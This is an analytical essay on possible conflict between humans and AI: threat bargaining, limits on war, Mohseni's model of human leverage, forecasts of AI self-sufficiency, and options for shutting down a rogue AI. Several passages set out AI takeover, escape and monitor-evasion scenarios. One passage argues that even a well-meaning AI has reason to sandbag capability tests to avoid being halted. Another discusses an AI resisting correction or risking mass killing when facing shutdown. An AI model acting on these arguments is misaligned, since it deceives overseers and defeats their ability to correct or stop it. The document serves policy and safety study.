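Clifton gives payoffs for a threatener that can commit to carrying out its threats. If the target gives in, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 2 and the target loses 10. The threatener gains on average from making a threat if the chance that the target gives in is above two in seven, or about 29%. The game has one equilibrium in which the threatener makes threats and the target gives in, and another in which the target always refuses and the threatener makes no threats. If each side acts on the equilibrium it prefers, the AI threatens a blackout, people refuse, and the blackout happens although neither side wanted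 it.

Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and one throws out the steering wheel to force the other to swerve. In his example, if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 10. In one equilibrium, each driver randomly goes straight 10% of the time, so they crash in one of every hundred games on average.

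AI systems might be good at this kind of commitment, since a program can carry out a threat automatically. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that tools for making an AI's promises believable could also make its threats believable. Such commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to automate their own threats. A government could automate a shutdown so that an AI would take the threat seriously, and then be unable to stop it after a false alarm. It is less clear that people would believe an AI's commitments, partly because, as Clifton notes, AI systems lack the signs of anger that make human threats convincing.

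One proposal tries to make failed threats harmless. A person who uses an AI agent to bargain could give it a surrogate goal, such as caring as much about someone burning $100 as about someone spending $100 to hurt its owner. A threatener could then threaten to burn its own money instead, and the owner would lose nothing if the threat were carried out. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in 101 scenarios. Each contained an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same. Training the model on examples worked much better than just instructing it, as did having it spot the money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one and answer the translation. The translation method also had the fewest side effects.

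The method could help if people let AI agents negotiate for them, but it wouldn't protect a government that bargained for itself. It also works only if the threatener believes that the agent really has the surrogate goal. And if an AI wanted to cut the power because a blackout would help it win, it would have no reason to burn money instead.

### The choice between limited and total war

If threats fail and fighting starts, each side must decide whether to fight a limited or a total war. Goldstein models this decision as a game.

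| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a total war | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| Humans fight a limited war | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If humans expect the AI to hold back, they get 0.4 by holding back too and 0.3 by going all out. If they expect it to go all out, they get 0 by holding back and 0.1 by going all out. The AI faces the same payoffs, so the game has two equilibria, limited war and total war. Each side gets four times as much from limited war, but should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

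This is an assurance game because an all-out attack on an opponent that is holding back is worth only 0.3. If it were worth 0.5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and both sides would go all out. In the game Goldstein built with Salib, a surprise attack is worth far more than mutual peace, and he doesn't explain why that temptation would disappear once a war had begun. It might, because a side already at war is on its guard and harder to surprise. But if an AI found a way to disable most of its enemies at once, the payoffs in the table would no longer apply.

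### Why human wars stay limited

Two enemies who both want a limited war must agree on the same limit, often without talking. Schelling argues that they look for a focal point, a conspicuous limit that each expects the other to notice. For example, people who have to name the same number without conferring tend to choose 1 because it stands out.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that limits on fighting have to differ in kind from the alternatives. In the Second World War, armies largely refrained from using poison gas on each other. They might have agreed to use gas only against soldiers, or only in defense, but those rules, unlike "no gas", would have raised questions about what counted. In the Korean War, the possible limits included the river on the northern border, the 38th parallel and the sharp distinction between atomic bombs and all other weapons. An army that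 retreats to a river can show that it means to stop there, while one that retreats a mile past it seems likely to keep going. Schelling thinks the two sides may keep to a poor limit because, once they break it, they may not find another in time.

Many limits on fighting also depend on each side having something similar to lose. In 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that American forces should aim at an enemy's military and spare its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities.

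Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI would lack most of these limits:

- Any general-purpose AI might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians whom people could spare in return for the safety of their own.
- AI systems may have no cities or farmland, and many of their data centers are inside human cities, where an attack on them would kill people.
- Biological weapons may not affect AI systems at all, and nuclear weapons may not seem to them a special category.
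- Distance protects human enemies from each other, since armies weaken as they move away from home. It may do little against an opponent that can act through a network.

The two sides would also have no treaty like the Geneva Conventions and no earlier war between them to set a precedent. They could not easily rely on tit for tat, with each side responding in kind, because some attacks may have no equivalent response. For example, people may have no equivalent way to respond if an AI shuts down a city's water supply.

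Schelling's own work suggests that this is too pessimistic, because he thinks two sides may accept a limit that clearly favors one of them if it is the only limit they can both see. A ban on biological weapons would protect only people, but an AI might keep to it if it expected a total war otherwise and had more to lose from that war than from the ban. It is harder to say whether the same limits would stand out to both people and AI systems.

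Experiments on language models are partly encouraging. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that reward matching answers, and compared them with people who had answered the same questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models matched one another about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice often depended on culture. Reasoning for longer didn't help. One model wrote elaborate justifications and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. But when asked to choose whatever was most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better on both sets.

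Another of their games is closer to a dispute over territory. Two players separately decide, without talking, who should own each disk on a board. If they agree about a disk, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. Aharon and colleagues matched a model's choices with those of students who had played earlier. The model did about as well as a simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player, so it could find something like a border with humans. This weakens the idea that AI systems would be too alien to recognize a limit, but it doesn't show that they would have a reason to respect one, since the model and the students were playing for the same disks.

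### Creating limits in advance

Goldstein proposes setting the missing limits before a war. One of his ideas, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that matches each human city to a cluster of AI computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking.

Szilard's story *The Voice of the Dolphins* describes how a price list might work between the United States and Russia. Russia names twelve American cities and says that if American troops enter Iraq, it will destroy one of them after four weeks' warning, so that everyone can leave. America threatens to destroy two Russian cities in response. Russia answers that destroying two cities for one would end with every city in both countries in ruins, and that it will accept only a one-for-one exchange, measured by population. An institute in Vienna quickly publishes the population of every city to prevent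 arguments.

People and AI systems would have no measure like population for comparing their losses. Four weeks' warning would give an AI enough time to copy itself elsewhere, so it would lose only hardware while people lost their homes. A workable list would have to cover things an AI couldn't move or quickly replace.

A price list can also be a tool for extortion. In the story, residents of the twelve cities lobby Washington until America withdraws its troops, and critics warn that Russia will now get its way on everything. The critics are wrong because Russia is content with the map as it is, but a misaligned AI might not be. Szilard also addresses the common objection that limits make war more likely by making it less terrible. He replies that threatening total destruction can't eliminate the chance of war, and that it makes any war that does happen far worse.

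Goldstein's second proposal is to keep civilian and military AIs clearly apart. This would protect AIs that do useful work, and would give the AI side something to lose if it cared about them. But it is harder to tell whether software is civilian or military than to recognize a soldier in uniform. A military AI could hide among the civilian ones, or a civilian AI could learn to fight within hours, and people who suspected this would soon stop sparing civilian AIs. The distinction would be more convincing if it applied to hardware, for example if civilian AIs ran only on machines that inspectors could visit.

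He also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A war could then be fought over the border, and each side would have land that the other could threaten, which would supply more of the missing symmetry than his other ideas. But the territory would also give AI systems the safe headquarters that they have to secure for themselves in Karnofsky's scenario, and people would be providing it before they knew whether the AIs were hostile. A border also wouldn't limit attacks that don't have to physically cross it. An AI in Antarctica could still attack a bank in Frankfurt over the internet, and people would have to decide whether that counted as an invasion.

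Goldstein's remedies also conflict with each other. He wants AI systems to be varied so that they find it hard to act together, but a side that can't act together can't keep to limits on fighting either. If a hundred independent groups of AIs were fighting and one released a pathogen, people might retaliate against all of them without waiting to find out which was responsible. Human governments have the same problem, since one could bomb a data center that the rest had agreed to leave alone.

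### Data centers, power plants and model weights

Some things that AI systems already depend on might serve as limits without anyone building a new state for them.

Data centers are large, countable and easy to see from above, so a rule against attacking them would be about as simple as a rule against using poison gas. But people are unlikely to accept it, because attacking data centers is one of their main ways to stop an AI. A rule that protected only some data centers would raise the same kinds of questions that made partial bans on gas unworkable.

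A rule against attacking power plants looks more promising, because people and AI systems both need electricity. Each side could answer an attack in kind, which Goldstein thinks isn't true of most other limits. But cyberattacks can slow a grid slightly or look like accidents, so a clear rule would probably have to forbid any interference at all, and people would have to give up cutting the power themselves.

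Model weights, the numbers that store what an AI has learned, offer a different way to limit a conflict. People could switch off a defeated AI but keep its weights unaltered, much as armies can take prisoners instead of killing them. An AI that expected to be stored would have more reason to surrender than one that expected to be deleted. But the AI couldn't easily check that people had kept their word, and people couldn't be sure that it had no hidden copies. An AI that cares only about its goals might also see little value in being stored while people pursue different goals.

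People could propose any of these limits without an AI's agreement. Schelling argues that one side can create a focal point just by announcing it, as long as the other side hears and nobody offers a rival proposal. He imagines two parachutists who have to find each other after landing. If one had once idly said that he would head for the highest hill in that situation, the other would go there even if he thought it a stupid choice. A government could publish its limits now, and they would probably be in the training data of later AI systems.

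Governments might have a reason not to discuss limits on a war with an AI. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might refuse to discuss limits because American leaders would be more willing to use atomic weapons if they expected a war to stay limited. People might similarly want an AI to believe that any attack would lead to total war. That could deter an AI that valued its survival, but it would also leave both sides without limits on the fighting if deterrence failed.

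A limit on fighting also has to hold long enough for someone to notice it. Schelling warned that in a restrained nuclear war, twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could ruin the chance of stopping. He wanted governments to decide in advance who would send and receive messages, and on whose authority. It is unclear who could speak for thousands of AI agents, or whether the agents would obey. AI systems may also act before anyone has time to respond, as one agent did in the Hugging Face attack.

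### Fear, lost status and scapegoats

The explanations so far assume that both sides calculate. Goldstein also borrows from research on why ethnic groups that have lived together peacefully turn to violence. The political scientist Roger Petersen emphasizes emotions that shift as people's surroundings change and they start to worry about their safety, wealth and place in society. Stuart Kaufman argues that ethnic conflict becomes violent when a group fears for its existence. Rapid gains in AI capabilities could cause both kinds of fear. Frightened people, unlike the declining side in a model of preventive war, don't need to estimate the odds correctly before they act.

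Loss of status may contribute to conflict even where nobody fears death. Goldstein warns that if people treat AI systems as inferiors, relations between humans and AI could come to resemble the worst ethnic conflicts. Members of a profession who looked down on AI as a tool and then lost their work to it would have a grievance that money might not settle. The comparison is imperfect because ethnic groups usually share the same emotions about status, and AI systems may not have them. But Clifton raises the possibility that systems trained on human behavior, or in competition with one another, could pick up habits such as punishing unfairness even when doing so harms them.

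Political leaders could also exploit these feelings by starting the diversionary war that Goldstein fears. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers did this in 1982, when they went to war over the Falkland Islands amid problems at home. Goldstein thinks AI systems would make especially tempting scapegoats because they aren't human. Leaders who want an easy victory would prefer an enemy that can't fight back, so they seem most likely to try this while AI systems are still weak. The result would then be a wave of shutdowns rather than a war, though in Saklakov's model unprovoked shutdowns can lead the remaining AIs to attack.

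Anger makes limits harder to keep once people have died. When the Crusaders took Jerusalem in 1099, they slaughtered its inhabitants. The historian Lynn Montross, whom Schelling quotes, attributes such massacres to the release of emotions that built up while the attackers suffered more than they could inflict. People who had endured months of blackouts might feel the same when they reached a data center. In Szilard's story, advisers tell the president that if Russia destroyed an American city, the public would demand the destruction of several Russian cities in return. A hurried poll finds that 85% of those with an opinion want only one destroyed, since they know their own city might be next. Some officials don't believe the poll and say people would answer differently once the city was really gone.

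## What humans can withhold or destroy

A threat against an AI works only if people can take away something it needs or values. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a paper from November 2026, Aydin Mohseni works out how much people could gain from such threats. People can withhold what they supply, such as labor, chips and electricity, or harm the AI, for example by destroying its data centers.

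Most bargaining models compare peace with war, but Mohseni compares it with life before AI. He does this to test the hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other and both gain from it. A settlement can be better for people than war and still leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

### How much an uncaring AI would give up

In Mohseni's model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. The cost people can impose if bargaining fails, k, is a fraction of the most the AI could produce. If the AI takes everything and people fight back, it ends up with θ − k. If it leaves people a share x and they keep working, it ends up with 1 − x. An AI that cares only about its own output therefore accepts a deal only if

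x < 1 − θ + k

Before AI, people had all the resources. If AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as before.

| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (k) | Limit on what the AI would give up | Can people get the 0.2 they need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | No |
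| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

When θ is 0.9 and k is 0.15, fighting would leave the AI with 0.75 of the resources, so it would give up anything less than 0.25 to avoid a fight. This assumes that keeping human workers, institutions and infrastructure running takes less than 0.25. If it takes more, the AI does better without human help and would give up at most about 0.17 to avoid the fight.

A deal that relies on the threat of damage is weak because the AI would be better off if people couldn't carry out the threat. If people get 0.2, the AI keeps 0.8, but it could have had 0.9 in a world without people. It would be giving them a share so that they don't wreck its data centers, and it would have a strong reason to look for a site they couldn't reach.

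Mohseni also expects k to shrink as AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and people can do no more damage than before, k falls from 0.15 to 0.015. This applies to damage of a fixed size, such as blowing up a warehouse. But cutting the power to half of an AI's data centers stops half of its output, however productive it has become. So k may depend more on how much of the AI's hardware people can still reach than on how capable the AI is.

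The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. He argues that even if AI is better than people at every task, its supply is limited, so people may keep well-paid jobs doing the work that is left over. Mohseni replies that this shows only that θ is below 1, and that what people add must also be worth more than the share they need. Smith acknowledges that if computing power can be made from energy, it could be profitable to starve people and use the energy to make more AI.

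People may also fail to get a good deal when one is possible. If the AI has all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, it will give people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would get if bargaining failed, whichever is more. If keeping them at work takes 0.05 of the resources and a breakdown would leave them with half their pre-AI welfare, they get that half, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions with k at zero. A deal that left both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but an uncaring AI and humans reached one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

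### Halting AI, and AIs that hide

People who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it early. In a two-period version of the model, people can halt AI development after the first period and keep the deal they have. If they let development continue, the two sides bargain again once the AI is more capable and less dependent. People halt development whenever they expect the later deal to be worse for them.

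A human veto may leave both sides worse off because, as in preventive war, the AI can't commit in advance to sharing its later gains. Unlike preventive war, a veto doesn't require people to attack anything. A commitment device, such as a limit built into the AI, is most useful if people demand it while they still have the veto.

An AI that cares somewhat about people can make the problem worse. Mohseni measures care as the weight an AI puts on human welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (it values nothing else). In his example, people wastefully halt an AI with a weight of 0 in 65% of the second-period situations he considers. At a weight of 0.8, the share rises to 86%, because the AI treats people so well that they have more to lose. The waste disappears only when the weight exceeds about 0.995.

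The two-period model also assumes that people can stop together. If one government stops and another carries on, the first may still lose its good deal once the second government's AI no longer depends on people.

To know when to halt an AI, people have to know how capable it is. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, because on average they expect to lose by letting one continue. A capable AI then has a reason to do badly on tests. If it values continuing at 10 and tests catch half of the AIs that hide their abilities, hiding is worthwhile as long as the disadvantages of hiding total less than 5. This applies to misaligned and well-meaning AIs alike, and a well-meaning AI has even more reason to hide because it also values the good it could do for people. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would therefore not show that its goals were bad.

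The result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise people would distrust a weak score too. For example, if continuing with a weak AI is worth 1 to people, continuing with a highly capable one is worth −4 on average, and tests again catch half of the capable AIs that hide their ability, then people accept weak scores as long as no more than a third of AIs are highly capable.

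Mohseni concludes that a rule for halting AI shouldn't depend on capability alone. A rule that also considered evidence about an AI's goals would give a well-meaning AI a reason to be open. His proof assumes that the well-meaning AI wants to keep running more than it wants people to make an informed choice. If developers trained an AI to be honest about its abilities even when honesty would get it shut down, the proof would not apply to it.

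### Leverage belongs to people nobody can replace

So far, we have treated people as one group that bargains together. Suppose instead that workers in two countries could run an AI's chip plants equally well, and the AI needs only one of the two groups. If one group asks for more than it would get by refusing to work, the other can ask for slightly less. They undercut each other until the AI has to give them only what they would get by refusing, no matter how badly it needs chips.

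A strike therefore gives workers leverage only if nearly everyone who could do the job joins it and machines can't replace them. Boycotts are harder still, because a company can usually replace a few lost customers, and one that sells mostly to other automated companies might not need the public at all. Control of chips looks stronger because so few companies and governments have it, but everyone else has to rely on them to use it well.

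Mohseni illustrates this with an elite of 5% of the population that controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence, θ, reaches 0.92. When θ is 0.5, the rest of the population stays better off only if the AI puts a weight of at least 0.81 on their welfare. The gap comes from his assumptions that the majority bargains from a weaker position and would suffer more from a breakdown. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, they would be better off at θ = 0.5 even if the AI put no weight on their welfare.

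Labor disputes in the chip industry in 2026 show how such leverage works between people. *Who corners AI profits?* (Chandran and Popko, 2026) describes how Samsung's union in South Korea demanded a larger share of the chip division's profits. The resulting deal paid chip workers up to 100 times as much as smartphone workers. About 18,000 members quit the union over the deal, according to *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (Tech Times, 2026). The union lost its majority status as a result, which left three rival unions of similar size. The dispute continued into the next round of talks, and by August the union on the consumer-device side was demanding extra pay worth 1,000 Samsung shares per employee, according to *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026).

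Micron's workers in Taiwan sought profit sharing like that of the Korean memory-chip makers instead of undercutting Korean workers. In October, their union voted 99% in favor of a strike to get it, according to The Korea Daily's *Micron Taiwan Strike* (2026). Mohseni's two groups of workers drive each other's pay down because the AI needs only one of them. But during a chip boom, the industry needs both, so each group can use the other's good deal to argue for a better one of its own.

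Workers without rare skills can also have leverage if they stop work together. In June, a strike by South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mix concrete disrupted the construction of chip plants for Samsung and SK Hynix (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*).

All of these workers were bargaining with companies for money, and none was trying to stop an AI. But an AI that needed chip workers could respond much as Samsung did, by paying the people it needed most and letting them fall out with everyone else. The workers best able to stop the AI would then have the most to lose if they tried.

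### Could an AI survive without people?

In a post for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger argues that an AI that killed everyone in today's world would probably doom itself, because it depends on people to keep it running. People operate and repair the grid that powers its data centers, and other people make the parts for that grid. The specialized chips that run AI last about five to seven years. To replace them, the AI would need one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which a few companies around the world handle each step. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.

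Heninger argues that even if a very intelligent AI could work all of this out, it couldn't be sure without trying, so it would be gambling its future on untested skills. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still take years to learn a trade. The AI could practice first, but people would notice a chip plant more easily than a hidden goal. It could also persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but it would need a great many of them, and they are scattered across the world.

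One reader fairly complained that Heninger never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. The AI would inherit millions of chips, enough to run a much smaller population of AIs for years and keep the rest as spares, perhaps on solar power. It wouldn't have to restart the whole chip industry right away. Killing everyone would still be a large gamble, but an AI might take it if people were about to shut it down anyway.

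Heninger also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, because otherwise it might not care whether it survived. He points out that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. An AI that killed everyone anyway would be committing something like murder-suicide, which people sometimes do.

His argument gives much more reason to doubt that AI would wipe people out than to doubt that it would rule them. Cotra noted at the start of 2026 that AI systems might take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for important physical work. Such systems would need power-plant operators and chip engineers, but they might have no use for most of the other eight billion people.

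### How far the dependence has fallen

Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone that would end this kind of leverage. If every person suddenly died, such a population could maintain its power plants, chip factories and robots, and keep copying itself indefinitely. Besides being capable, the AIs would have to control the necessary machines already or be able to build them. Cotra expects companies to hand this work to AI as soon as it can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper, and thinks regulation and habit would delay them by a couple of years at most.

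Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years of the start of 2026 and more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree first about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" are the main problem, in which case better AI could quickly make use of the bodies that factories already produce. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way from ready. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a person can work for decades, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. He mentions sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed about to become widespread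 six years earlier but still haven't.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra answers that AI companies will have trained their systems on that work by then because there is so much money in it, and that very capable AIs would learn the rest by trial and error. Alternatively, she thinks a superintelligent AI could direct people and robots in laboratory research until it has microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that this could happen quickly.

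So far, the physical evidence is closer to Lee's view. Meta has been testing two-armed robots on network cables at its Iowa data center since June 2025. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), they are still slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots have grayscale cameras that can't tell a green warning light from a red one, and none of its robots can handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. One worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs, but Meta would still need people at every site for the rest. It is also setting up programs to train thousands of electricians, plumbers and mechanical workers a year.

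Shipments of humanoid robots are rising fast, but estimates of the total differ. Counterpoint Research, a market research company, counted more than 16,000 shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That implies about 22,000 in the first half of the year, but *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry group's count of more than 40,000 from China alone in the same period. By Counterpoint's count, most of the recent growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, and these robots do little to make AI independent of humans.

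At the third quarter's rate, factories would ship about 64,000 humanoid robots a year. If that number doubled every year, it would pass 10 million after eight years. That growth is compatible with Cotra's forecast if the robots can do the work and keep doing it, which Lee doubts.

Cotra guesses that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls. Lee expects the number to fall slowly, because work that needs a person only 1% of the time still needs one in the right place, such as a particular mine in Chile. He also thinks that, at least a decade before AI systems become fully independent of people, they could run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did whatever physical tasks they were told to. He doesn't think people would put up with it, and hopes they wouldn't.

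The number of people an AI needs matters for resistance because the AI would struggle to coerce tens of millions. Cotra points out that once it needs only thousands, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A smaller group can organize a strike more easily, and each member has more power. But a smaller group is also easier to bribe or guard, and the AI may need to win over only some of its members.

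### Would an AI that needed nothing leave people alone?

If θ reaches 1 and people can do the AI no harm, an uncaring AI loses by leaving them any resources. Competition between AIs wouldn't help. Rival AIs may offer people more for their cooperation, but never more than the 1 − θ it adds, which is now zero. Contracts and property rights for AI wouldn't help either, because the AI would gain nothing from the trade they protect.

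Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching anything of theirs. But it could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, without any campaign against the animals. The comparison is limited because people controlled horse breeding, and horses couldn't vote, own land or destroy tractor factories.

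Whether the AI would compete for those resources depends on its goals. Mohseni's most pessimistic result assumes that they are insatiable, meaning that the value an AI gets from one more unit of resources keeps growing with its capability, without limit, compared with the value people would get from it. If people need a share of 0.2 and the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, the weight it must put on human welfare rises from about 0.84 at a capability of 10 to 0.98 at 100 and 0.998 at 1,000. (These numbers depend on the units he uses for each side's welfare, though the upward trend doesn't.)

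The result depends heavily on this assumption. About 42% of his combinations required a weight of at least 0.9 when he let the AI's goals grow in value with its capability, and none did when he didn't. The result also changes if people need much less. Greenblatt estimated that sparing people might require an AI to give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. If the share people need were a billionth, an AI with a capability of 1,000 would have to give their welfare a weight of only about 0.000003. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need only up to a point, while an open-ended goal can use whatever is left. That is a good answer if AI is confined to Earth, where a share of 0.2 might be realistic, but it is weaker if the AI can expand into space and is willing to wait.

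Even if feeding people takes few resources, they might still want to be able to correct the AI, and it may not want correction even if its goals are modest. In an extension of the model, people give control a weight of 0.2 and consumption a weight of 0.8. If their control would change the AI's goal 20% of the time, the AI accepts that control only if it puts a weight of at least 0.5 on human welfare. At 80%, the weight has to be at least 0.8. Better oversight is therefore harder for the AI to accept, which is a reason to install it while people still have other leverage.

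Without leverage, people depend on AIs continuing to care about them. AIs that give resources away may grow more slowly than AIs that keep everything. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources, and monitors take half of the resources of any selfish AI they catch. The monitors must then catch more than 40% of selfish AIs to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are themselves AIs, they catch fewer as selfish AIs join them. Monitors that catch 80% at first can stop the spread only while fewer than half of all AIs are selfish. Above that point, too few honest monitors remain, and the selfish AIs take over. Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population of AIs they watch.

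## Resistance that damages the people who resist

In Mohseni's model, k measures the harm people can do to an AI but not the harm they would do to themselves in the process. AI systems need electricity, networks and computers, and so do hospitals, water pumps and supermarkets. Armies have sometimes burned their own country's crops to keep them from an invader, and people fighting an AI might face a similar choice about the power grid.

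The self-inflicted harm can be small if people know where the AI is running. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND says in Hall's article *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026) that a local cutoff switch is technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He says doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

Finding a rogue AI may be the hard part of shutting it down. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could host a rogue AI are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could have produced it. If authorities can't tell which machines the AI is using, Gruetzemacher thinks they may have to disable infrastructure indiscriminately, including infrastructure that people need to survive.

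### A test for desperate measures

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He assumes the AI can keep running without human maintainers, so people couldn't stop it by refusing to maintain it.

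He sets a test for the most destructive of his three options, and it applies equally to the other two. A measure must hurt the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it hurts people's ability to survive and keep responding. A blackout that disables half of an AI's computers could still fail this test if the people hunting for the other half can no longer talk to each other.

His most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. Vermeer thinks this could work only under four conditions:

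- The pulses disable enough of the AI's hardware. Nobody can know this without trying it, because walls, surge protection and the design of each device all reduce the damage. Large computing centers may be well shielded, while the grid that serves everyone is more exposed.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons. One detonation would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. The contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100.
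- The attack passes his test. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people had lost the power, computers and communications they needed to fight it.
- Other nuclear powers don't retaliate. The United States would be using its nuclear arsenal to cripple their infrastructure, which would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

An American president could try to explain the attack to other governments beforehand. But they would have little time to check the explanation, and they would have another reason to doubt it if the AI could forge messages. Vermeer concludes that the attack may not be a viable option. Even that conclusion seems too generous, because he also notes that cutting power to the data centers would do less damage if people know which ones to target.

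### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies, but it wouldn't destroy the existing copies. The internet also has few central points of failure. It has more than a thousand exchange points where networks connect and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks nobody could physically disconnect all of it in time.

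Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, because American organizations run most of its central servers. Most name lookups would fail after about a day. But the directory exists because people find names easier to use than numbers, and an AI could store the numbers and keep working without it. This shutdown could therefore fail Vermeer's test badly by cutting people off while barely slowing the AI.

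Disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks would affect both sides more equally, but the United States would need control of many companies abroad. A capable AI might also find new routes through machines it already controlled. Even if the shutdown worked, people would still have to find and remove every copy of the AI, and organize the search without the internet.

Gruetzemacher is less dismissive of a shutdown, because even a partial one could disrupt the AI, though he expects the AI to keep spreading. A delay is valuable if people can use it better than the AI can. Emergency services with working radios and printed plans might be able to, but a government that runs everything through online services probably couldn't.

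### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools are more likely to work against a rogue AI than the other options he considers, though they are still speculative. One type would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. People would lose computing power they needed too, and the rogue AI might exploit any off-switch the tool's makers had built in.

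The other type, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It would have a big advantage because its owners could give it entire data centers, while the rogue AI might have to break into scattered devices to steal computing power.

Keeping control of the hunter would be difficult. Restrictions that make it safe might also make it too weak to win, but if it has enough freedom to win, it could become a second rogue AI. Karnofsky's warning about a balance of power among AI systems applies here, because a hunter protects people only if it is on their side. Building the hunter from the same model as its target would be risky, given how readily copies of one model cooperated in the Hugging Face attack.

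If the hunter worked, it would do much less damage to ordinary life than a pulse or an internet shutdown. It is also the only one of the three that could permanently remove the AI without destroying the hardware it ran on.

### Hostile AI and accidents

Gruetzemacher divides his three grades of response (Classes 0, 1 and 2) according to what went wrong. Loss of control is adversarial if an AI is deliberately working against people, and accidental otherwise. An accidental loss could occur, for example, if many AI systems competed for electricity or money so quickly that they exhausted the supply before anyone could step in.

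| Class | Response to a hostile AI | Response to an accident | Damage from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve | At most, one facility goes offline |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdown of AI systems nationally, splitting up networks | Severe economic damage and shortages |
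| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once | Catastrophic, with billions likely to lose medical care, food or water |

An accident stops once people break the connection that drives it. Stock exchanges already do something similar when they temporarily halt trading after a steep fall. Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers of this kind for AI, and thinks governments could install them now with little political difficulty. A hostile AI will adapt to whatever people do, so against one he recommends stepping up the response gradually. Someone with authority should approve each step, and people should keep it in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

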